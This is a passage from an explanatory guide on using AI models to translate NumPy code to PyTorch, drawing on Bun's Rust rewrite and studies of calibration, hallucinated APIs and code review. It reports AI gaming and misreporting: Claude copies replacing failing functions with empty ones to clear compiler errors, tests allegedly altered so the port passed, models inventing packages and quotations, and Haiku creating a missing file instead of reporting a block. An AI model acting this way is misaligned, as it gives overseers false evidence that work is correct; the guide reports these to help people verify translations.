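*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating a whole program at once rather than step by step. Sumner wrote a guide to the conversion, tried it on three files, and then had up to 64 copies of Claude translate all 1,448 files before anything compiled. Sorting out files that depended on each other then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. Some copies of Claude got rid of errors by replacing the affected functions with empty ones, until Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

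The goals were, in order, to get the program to print its version number, run a single test file, and run the whole test suite. On Linux, the final version passed 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. According to Sumner, nobody skipped or deleted any tests. heise's *AI Porting* reports criticism that some old tests were changed so the Rust version would pass, which would weaken the comparison.

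Translating Bun all at once avoided the need for temporary code connecting the two languages, but Bun had two advantages that a NumPy program usually lacks. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions, and the Rust compiler could list thousands of errors at a time. Python would report many of the same errors only one at a time, so it is better to translate a NumPy program to PyTorch in small steps.

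Bun's large test suite missed 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran that line, but the Rust version left it out of the finished program, so test builds worked while live page updates sometimes failed for users. In another case, a temporary value of 64 remained where the original had used 2,048, and large projects hit a limit they had never reached before. Bun (2026) released the first official version in Rust on August 20.

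Users can also depend on behavior that nobody thought to test. This was the main difficulty when Anthropic moved the service that customers use to reach its models from Python to Rust. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) says that Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. To check it, the company used the old service as the reference, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences.

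A smaller project can do the same by running both versions on its real work for a while and logging every difference. The formula for random tests also gives a rough estimate of how long to continue, if the inputs are independent and later ones resemble them. A program that behaves differently at the end of the year still needs a test with December's data.

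## Ask the model to mark the lines it is unsure of

The prompt can ask the model to label how sure it is of each library call and to leave a visible gap where it knows no equivalent. This can reveal mistakes sooner than running the two versions side by side for weeks. The labels take little effort and help a translator decide where to look first, but they are a poor guide to which lines to skip, because models also write wrong code without expressing doubt.

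### Label every call

A prompt for this could read:

```
Translate this function from NumPy to PyTorch 2.15.
Add a comment to every line that calls PyTorch:
  EXACT      same result for every input the original accepts
  REWRITTEN  different call or arguments; state what changed
  UNSURE     state what you are unsure about
Name the documentation page that each label relies on.
If you know no counterpart, do not write a substitute. Call a
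function that raises NotImplementedError instead.
```

Suppose the original is this short function:

```python
def summarize(t, x, y):
    h = np.clip(np.interp(t, x, y), 0, 1)
    return np.median(h), np.std(h)
```

The answer might look like this (the example is made up):

```python
def interp(t, x, y):
    raise NotImplementedError("no counterpart known for np.interp")

def summarize(t, x, y):
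    h = torch.clip(interp(t, x, y), 0, 1)  # EXACT (torch.clip)
    m = torch.median(h)                    # EXACT (torch.median)
    s = torch.std(h, correction=0)         # REWRITTEN (torch.std): divisor
    return m, s
```

The gap is useful because it stops the program with a clear message, and the translator can fill it with the `np.interp` replacement built earlier. The label on `torch.median` is wrong because PyTorch returns the lower of two middle values. The page name makes this quick to check with `help(torch.median)`.

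Two commands list what needs attention:

```
grep -nE "UNSURE|NotImplementedError" translated.py
grep -n "torch\." translated.py | grep -vE "EXACT|REWRITTEN|UNSURE"
```

The first search finds the doubtful lines and the gaps, including gaps in code that no test has run. The second finds unlabeled lines that use `torch.`, which can include import lines, but it misses method calls such as `x.clone()`.

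### During the translation, afterwards, or from another model

Labeling uncertain lines takes the least work during the translation, which is also the only time the model can leave a gap instead of inventing a call. But the model writes the code and the labels together, so an error about `torch.median` can make both the line and its label wrong.

Permission to decline may not be enough either. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) told four small open models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". The prompt set a penalty for mistakes but none for declining. Asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, one model wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares. They report the same tendency in all four models but don't give a rate.

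If you ask after the program is written, the model can use the whole program when it rates each line. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had GPT-4o rate its confidence in each line of its own finished programs from 0 to 1. To identify the wrong lines, they had stronger models make the smallest change that would get the program to pass the tests, and counted the changed lines as errors. When that failed, they compared the program with a known solution if there was one.

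They compared these ratings with three other signals. The first was the probability GPT-4o had given to each piece of text as it wrote the code. The second was how often each piece of code appeared in five more generated versions of the program, so a piece that appeared in three of the five had a confidence of 60%. The third was a probe, a small program trained to recognise errors from the internal state of a model that reads the code.

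The table shows how often each method gave a randomly chosen correct line a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rates its own lines | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Five more versions | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities while writing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
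| Probe, trained on the other three collections | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The first three collections are programming exercises, while RepoCod comes from popular GitHub projects and is the closest of the four to real translation work. GPT-4o's ratings were excellent on the short HumanEval+ exercises but poor on RepoCod, where generating more versions worked best. GPT-4o is now old, so current models may rate their lines better, but a good result on short exercises is weak evidence of how well the ratings will work on a real project.

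A translator can use the same idea by asking for the translation several times and looking more closely at the lines that differ. A line that is the same in every version can still be wrong, because models often repeat an error, as they did on ORCA's conversion tasks.

A second model may notice errors that the first one missed, but its verdicts also need checking, as o3-mini's results as a judge showed. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, a judge estimating whether whole programs were correct scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the same kind of scale, barely better than guessing. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate prompts make a model criticise correct code and defend its verdict with persuasive but misleading reasons. A short request that includes the original function and the relevant documentation is safer than a long list of things to look for.

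Having the model label uncertain lines as it translates takes little extra effort, so it is always worth doing. A second opinion is most useful for functions that are hard to test.

### Confidence and correctness

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the lines it rates at 90%, nine in ten should be correct. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

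(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability that a line is correct, and o is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. But in a program that is 95% correct, a model can get a low score by giving every line 95%. The skill score therefore compares the result with that lazy method:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of lines that are correct. With q = 0.95, giving every line a 95% chance of being correct yields a Brier score of 0.0475 and a skill of zero. Giving every line 99% yields 0.0491 and a slightly negative skill, because the higher confidence adds more squared error on the ten or so wrong lines in every 200 than it removes on the correct ones.

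GPT-4o's ratings of its own lines had a skill of 0.37 on HumanEval+ but −0.98 on RepoCod, where its error was about twice that of the lazy method. Gros and Devanbu adjusted the ratings using lines whose correctness they knew. This raised the skill on RepoCod to only 0.03, so the main problem was that the ratings hardly separated good lines from bad ones, not just that they were too high.

Newer models can also be far too confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions, not code. GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers. Its average confidence in those answers was about 98, but only about 82% were right, which is nine times as many errors as that confidence implied. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Overconfidence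 therefore varies by model, and stronger models have come out since.

If the model's confidence scores are nearly all 98, they also don't show which lines to check first. It may help to ask for a ranking instead, such as the five calls most likely to be wrong, because the model then has to pick some calls over others.

The probabilities that a model assigns while writing are no better, especially for code that uses libraries. Rathnasuriya and Yang averaged these probabilities over each program. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's average was 0.943 for correct programs and 0.956 for incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it was 0.897 and 0.920. For both models, none of the programs in the tenth with the highest averages were correct.

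Those models solved only 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks, so this is an extreme case. The two stronger models in the study did not show this reversal, but their averages for correct and incorrect programs were almost identical.

There is evidence that models' internal states contain more information about their errors than their output shows. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on the internal states of open models. In the best setting, a probe scored a correct program higher than an incorrect one 90% of the time. Finding the faulty line was much harder when correct and incorrect programs were mixed. But when the program was known to be wrong, one of the three lines ranked most likely to be faulty contained an error 81% of the time.

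Most translators cannot read a model's internal state, and asking the model a question is not the same as probing it. Still, the result suggests asking after a test has failed, when "which three lines most likely caused this?" is a more promising question than "are any of these lines wrong?"

Training could make stated doubts more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence became uncertain on many questions it had previously answered wrongly with high confidence. The study again tested question answering, and on one set of questions the model still gave some wrong answers with moderate confidence. Most training still rewards guessing, as described earlier.

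### When the thing requested does not exist

The most important lines for the model to mark are those where a library function has no counterpart in the target language. *Refusing the Impossible* measured how often models recognise that they cannot do what a user asks. The researchers wrote 270 impossible requests in six programming languages. Some named a package, function or compiler option that does not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The researchers also wrote 91 possible requests that were nearly identical to some of the impossible ones. Seventeen open models, dating from 2023 to 2026, each answered every request once.

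For 54% of the impossible requests, the models wrote code based on something false or invented. They refused 31% and gave a sound answer to the rest, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The share of requests that led to code based on something false or invented ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible mathematics but only somewhat better with invented names:

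| Type of request | Four smallest models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible name that does not exist | 88% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 85% |

One request was for help loading settings with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist. Of the 17 models, 16 answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

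An answer can be invented even when it names a source. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate, described the nonexistent `@secure-io/sanitize` as a Microsoft library. A reader who trusts Microsoft may see no reason to look the package up. Another model, gpt-oss 120B, made up a quotation from an Intel manual to support a false claim about processors. The page names in the labels therefore help only if somebody opens the pages.

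About 66% of the false or invented answers came with no warning. Another 19% included a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. This split is approximate because a model sorted the answers, and people agreed with it on only 67% of the ones they checked. The three best models gave such warnings in 29% of their false answers, compared with 4% for two of the oldest.

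Nobody had asked these models to mark uncertain lines, so a prompt that asks for labels may produce more warnings. The study also did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT.

A refusal was a far more reliable signal than the absence of one. The models refused about 1,400 impossible requests but only one of the 1,547 possible ones. If a model flags a function as having no known PyTorch counterpart, the translator should look for a replacement. Functions in the translation may still be invented even if the model flags nothing.

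The wording of the request also mattered. Models gave false answers to 64% of requests for an example "for our internal docs", but to 43% of requests from users who said they were learning the language. The two groups asked about different topics, but the first still had the higher rate after the researchers adjusted for this. A request to convert a file also sounds like routine work, which is another reason to ask first which calls have no counterpart.

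### Some models stop and others guess

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they lack something they need. The task had eight groups of Python files, and each group depended on a number stored in a separate file for that group. The researchers deleted these eight separate files, which made a correct solution impossible, and counted how often each agent reported that it was blocked.

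| Model | Runs in which it reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 |

In most of the other runs, the agents carried on without the numbers. In three runs, Haiku created a missing file itself. Eight runs per model is a small sample, but the difference between Opus and GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance. A separate set of 96 runs with Haiku gave a rate of 13.5%, close to its one in eight here.

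A function that PyTorch never had is harder to notice than a deleted file, so even Opus may miss some gaps in a translation. A translator can test the model by adding a call to an invented function, such as `np.smooth_join`, to a copy of the original code. If the model translates the call without comment, there is little reason to trust its labels on other lines.

Once a model reports a gap, giving it the missing information usually works. Mohammadi and colleagues also had models upgrade programs that used made-up libraries. None of 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements without the libraries' rules, but 299 of 300 met at least nine when the prompt included the rules and the source files.

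But the information has to be correct. When a written standard contradicted good working code, agents followed the standard every time, even where it required worse code. A wrong entry in the list of counterparts could likewise be worse than no entry.

Simply asking the model to rewrite its doubtful lines is a bad idea. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) had three small models generate a new program whenever a measure of uncertainty was high. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six combinations of model and test set, because the new programs often replaced correct ones.

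Generating new versions until one passed the tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. Much of that gain is automatic, because the same tests determined when to stop and whether the result counted as correct. But the comparison supports testing a marked line before changing it.

### Whether marks help the person checking

In the workshops for *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022), which included code translation, programmers thought that marks on individual lines would draw attention to weak code. They also wanted to know what had caused the doubt, and some suggested that the model should wait for a person to settle it. With the prompt above, the model should give a reason with each `UNSURE` so that the reader can see what caused the doubt.

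*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a similar complaint about changes that span several files. A model may present every part of a change the same way even when its confidence varies widely from part to part, so the reviewer has to check everything carefully.

Whether marks help depends on what they are based on. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), programmers completed three tasks with three versions of a code completion tool, one without highlighting. Gros and Devanbu report that the study found highlighting useful when it was based on corrections people had made to the code. The paper's title suggests that the model's own probabilities were not a good enough basis, which fits the later results, where those probabilities barely separated correct code from incorrect code.

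### An illustrative case

Suppose a translation has 200 lines, of which 10 are wrong, and the model marks 20 lines as unsure, of which 6 are wrong.

| | Lines | Wrong lines | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Unmarked | 180 | 4 | 2.2% |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The precision of the marks, or the share of marked lines that are wrong, is 6/20 = 30%. Their recall, the share of wrong lines that the model marked, is 6/10 = 60%. Most of the marks are false alarms, but checking the marked lines first still saves time. Twenty lines chosen at random would contain only one error on average. If each line takes a minute to check, a reviewer finds six errors in the first 20 minutes but could need three more hours to find the other four.

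Those four errors are still in the program. Even at an error rate of 2.2%, one wrong `torch.std` can change every result that depends on it.

The translator could ask the model to mark more lines. If the model marked 60 lines and 9 of them were wrong, recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 15% and one error would remain among the 140 unmarked lines.

In a real translation, nobody knows the total number of errors, so the translator can work out the precision but not the recall. Tests can give a rough estimate of recall. If they reveal five errors and the model had marked three of those lines, its recall on that small sample is 60%. The true figure is probably lower if the model also fails to mark the errors that tests miss. The translator can use the marks to choose which lines to check first, but unmarked lines need the same tests as marked ones.

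## Read the translation beside the original

The tests and the model's own labels can both miss an error, such as a dropped branch that no test reaches. Someone who compares the translation with the original can still see that the branch is missing. But people overlook many errors when they read code, so it is better to follow a fixed procedure than to scan the translation for anything odd.

### Match the blocks, then check each call

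With the two files side by side, a reviewer can go through the original from top to bottom and find the code that replaces each loop, condition, return value and error message. Starting from the original is important because missing code leaves no trace in the translation. The reviewer can then check the translation for anything that has no source in the original. A new `interp` function is fine because PyTorch has none, but a new `try` block that hides errors is a problem.

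This script counts the main kinds of block in each file:

```python
import ast
from collections import Counter

kinds = (ast.If, ast.For, ast.While, ast.Try, ast.Raise, ast.Return)
for path in ("original.py", "translated.py"):
    tree = ast.parse(open(path).read())
    print(path, Counter(type(node).__name__ for node in ast.walk(tree)
                        if isinstance(node, kinds)))
```

The counts can differ for good reasons, for example when one PyTorch call replaces a loop, but the reviewer should be able to explain every difference.

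The next step is to check each library call with both documentation pages open. A comparison tool such as `diff` is a poor guide here, because it highlights only the lines that changed, and a call like `v.repeat(2)` is wrong because it stayed the same. The table shows six things to check, each with a mistake that does not stop the program:

| Check | Original | Faulty translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
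| Defaults | `np.meshgrid(x, y)` | `torch.meshgrid(x, y)` | Swaps rows and columns, because `indexing` has a different default |
| Axes | `np.cumsum(x)` | `torch.cumsum(x, dim=0)` | Adds up each column of a grid separately, not the whole grid |
| Shapes | `y.reshape(-1, 1)` | `y.unsqueeze(0)` | Makes one row instead of one column |
| Data types | `n.astype(np.int64)` | `n.int()` | Uses 32 bits, so numbers above about 2.1 billion come out wrong |
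| Shared memory | `b = a.flatten()` | `b = a.flatten()` | Changing `b` can also change `a`, because NumPy always copies the data and PyTorch often does not |
| Random numbers | `random.randint(1, 6)` | `torch.randint(1, 6, (1,))` | Never draws a 6 |

The shared-memory mistake is especially hard to find by testing, because `flatten` returns the right numbers and wrong values appear only if the program changes `b` and later uses `a`.

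The reviewer has to read the documentation as far as the parameters. The pages for NumPy's `split` and PyTorch's `torch.split` both begin by describing a function that cuts data into pieces that share memory with the original. Only the parameter descriptions show that, as described earlier, an integer sets the number of pieces in NumPy but the length of each piece in PyTorch. They also show that a list gives the positions of the cuts in NumPy but the lengths of the pieces in PyTorch. With five rows of data, `[1, 4]` produces pieces of one, three and one rows in NumPy, and pieces of one and four rows in PyTorch. `torch.tensor_split`, the PyTorch counterpart given earlier, also treats lists as NumPy does.

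### An example with two errors

This function cuts a list of measurements in half and returns the higher of the two averages. It can also remove missing values first.

```python
# Original
def best_half(x, drop_missing=False):
    if drop_missing:
        x = x[~np.isnan(x)]
    halves = np.split(x, 2)
    return max(np.mean(h) for h in halves)

# Translation
def best_half(x, drop_missing=False):
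    halves = torch.split(x, 2)
    return max(torch.mean(h) for h in halves)
```

The first error is the call to `torch.split`. Given the numbers 1 to 6, the original makes two groups of three, with averages of 2 and 5, and returns 5. The translation makes three groups of two and returns 5.5. A name check misses this error because `torch.split` exists. A test with six numbers catches it, but a test with four passes because both versions then make two pairs.

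The second error is the missing `if`. No test catches it unless it sets `drop_missing=True` and includes a missing value. A coverage report on the translation can show 100%, because the missing lines are not there to count. Measuring coverage on the original while recording its results is more useful, because the report then shows that no test ran the line inside the `if`. The code checker Pylint can also help:

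```
pylint --disable=all --enable=unused-argument translated.py
```

It reports that the function never uses `drop_missing`. This works only because the model kept the parameter when it dropped the code.

In this example, reading is a better way than testing to find the missing code. Someone who matches the blocks will quickly see that the `if` has no counterpart, and the counting script shows it too. The wrong `split` is easier to miss by eye because the two lines look like a perfect match, so testing is a better way to find it.

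### Plot both results

If the result is a curve or an image, a plot can reveal a mistake faster than a list of numbers. Here `old` and `new` hold the results of the two versions at the positions `t`:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

new = new.detach().cpu().numpy()
fig, (top, bottom) = plt.subplots(2, sharex=True)
top.plot(t, old)
top.plot(t, new, "--")
bottom.plot(t, new - old)
plt.show()
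```

The upper plot shows both curves and the lower one shows their difference. On a curve that runs from 0 to 100, an error of 0.5 is hardly wider than the line, but it fills the lower plot because that plot has its own scale. A constant difference suggests a wrong constant, while a difference that is largest where the curve is steep suggests that one version has shifted the curve sideways.

For an image with one value per pixel, Matplotlib's `imshow` by default scales the colors to that image's lowest and highest values, so the two pictures look identical even if the translation halves every value. Passing the same `vmin` and `vmax` to both calls prevents this. Plotting the difference between the two images also helps, since a shift of one pixel shows up as outlines around the objects.

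A plot shows only the positions it includes, which is why the faulty `np.interp` replacement from the forum looked correct to its author. A plot is a useful addition to a numerical comparison but can't replace one.

### Comparing changes and running tests

Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *MIGRATELIB*, judged AI-written code by comparing it with human developers' code and by running tests. They collected 314 cases in which developers had moved a Python project from one library to a similar one, such as from `requests` to `aiohttp`, both of which send requests over the internet. Three models then repeated each move, and GPT-4o did best.

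For the comparison, a program found the changes identical to the developers', and people reviewed the rest using the documentation. The researchers could check far fewer projects by running tests. Of the 314 projects, 218 had tests, but they could get the tests to run in only 46. The tests reached the changed code in 27 of those, and in 25 of the 27, at least one such test passed on the developers' version.

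| Verdict on GPT-4o's work | Comparison (314 projects) | Tests (25 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57% | 64% |
| All required changes correct, but behaviour changed elsewhere | 18% | – |
| Partly correct | 20% | 8% |
| Entirely wrong | 5.7% | 28% |

The gap between 57% and 64% means little, because a single project changes the second figure by four points. The results differ more on failures. Every correct change earns credit in the comparison, so a whole project is rarely marked wrong, but when the program runs, a single error can make every test fail. For example, GPT-4o sometimes used functions from a newer version of the library than the project could run, and such a call can look right beside the documentation but still stop the program.

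The comparison also caught changes that tests can easily miss. In one project, the model added code to handle an error that the original had not handled. It also mixed up two real functions, writing `get`, which fetches data, instead of `post`, which sends data. Elsewhere it left out an argument that the developer had written, which was correct because the argument's value was the default. A reviewer therefore has to look up the default before calling an omission a mistake.

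Even expert reviewers did not agree well enough in the first round on what counted as correct, so they discussed their differences and revised their written rules. Agreement then rose to 0.83 for one pair of reviewers and 0.73 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A team that shares the reading of a translation should also agree in advance on which differences are acceptable.

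Arguments probably need the closest checking. In these results, GPT-4o got 98% of the import lines and 93% of the function calls right, but only 77% of the changes in which an argument needed a different type or value.

The reviewer should also open files that do not import NumPy. Islam and colleagues point out that a file can use a library without importing it, by calling a method on an object that another file passes in. For example, a search for `import numpy` will miss a file without the import whose helper function receives an array `x` and calls `x.copy()`.

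### Code that passes its tests but fails review

The people who maintain a project may reject code even if it passes the tests. In a study by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to a program) without knowing who had written them. Most of the patches had passed automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

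Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style, which does not affect a program's results. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), looked at much larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. The researchers then reviewed the code themselves for faults such as missing tests or documentation and hard-to-maintain code. They concluded that test scores overestimate what the model can do.

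Tests that a model supplies with its own code need particular care. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to speed up programs. For 17 of 28 accepted changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change worked. A translator can check a test by deliberately putting an error into the translation, such as `torch.split(x, 2)` in the example above. If the test still passes, it does not catch that error.

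A failed test can be misleading too. OpenAI warns that tests written for a specific change can be too strict. When a test fails, someone has to read the code to decide whether the translation or the test is wrong.

### How well people find errors

Programmers are worse at finding errors in AI-written code than they believe. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line that states what must be true of the result). The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. More experienced programmers did no better.

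In the hardest case, the function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, each listed once. The assertion wrongly included repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it expected [1, 1], but the function correctly returned [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the mistake. Working through one example with a repeated number would have exposed it.

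A second reviewer helps less with errors that are hard to notice. If two reviewers each miss half of the errors independently, together they miss a quarter. But if each has only a 10% chance of noticing a particular error, both will miss it 81% of the time.

The programmers in the experiment checked assertions rather than translations, and half of the assertions were wrong, a far higher error rate than in a typical translation. But the task is similar, because they also had to decide whether two pieces of code agreed.

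Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. These programmers usually compared the function and the assertion part by part when most people in the main experiment had judged the assertion correctly. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition. The numbers are small, but they support matching blocks over judging whether the code looks right.

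Explanations of the assertions did not help either. When an explanation left out a condition, the programmers were more confident than with no explanation, but they judged 54.3% of the assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% without one. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Still, it seems wise to compare the code before reading the model's summary of its changes.

Being told that a model wrote the code may not make people read it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to AI. The reviewers spent up to 60% longer on the labelled passages, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers planted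 faults in the files but did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Many people don't read the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts by researchers who had used AI for a programming task, including 24 translations. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, reading it in 19.4%, comparing the output with an earlier or known result in only 7.5%, and using automated tests in 2.8%. Their confidence in their checking had no reliable link to the method they used. It depended more on how much they trusted the AI and themselves.

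An AI reviewer does not solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems than without them, but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

### Which code to read in full

These results are also a good reason not to read everything. At one minute per line, one person would need more than four working years to read Bun's half-million lines and might still miss half of the errors. Tests that compare the translation with the original run in seconds and check every line they reach in the same way. If a function only turns numbers into numbers and its output matches the original's on thousands of well-chosen inputs, reading every line of it probably adds little.

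Many existing projects do not have tests that strong. When Islam and colleagues looked for well-tested projects for a second experiment, they found 1,357 in which the tests ran and nearly all passed. In 557 of these, the tests covered less than 80% of the code. A translator who can still run the original can add more tests, but some code is worth reading however good they are:

- **Code that no test runs.** This often includes error handling and rarely used options. The coverage report on the original shows where it is.
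- **Code whose effects do not appear in the compared results.** A program may delete files, save settings or add a penalty during training. The loss functions that Google's system left out belong here too, if the test compares only the model's predictions.
- **Calls whose arguments had to change.** GPT-4o made many of its mistakes there, and both lines can look right.
- **The replacement functions and the tests.** They are usually short, and an error in either can affect the whole translation.
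- **Code that could do serious harm if it is wrong.** Examples are a calculation of a drug dose or a payment.

Reading everything is usually practical for a small program, since Google's experts needed only a few hours per model, including repairs. In a larger program, the lines that the AI marked as uncertain are a good place to start. Short sessions are best, because Kaufman and Murali found in a pilot for their experiment that people began to lose attention after ten short functions.
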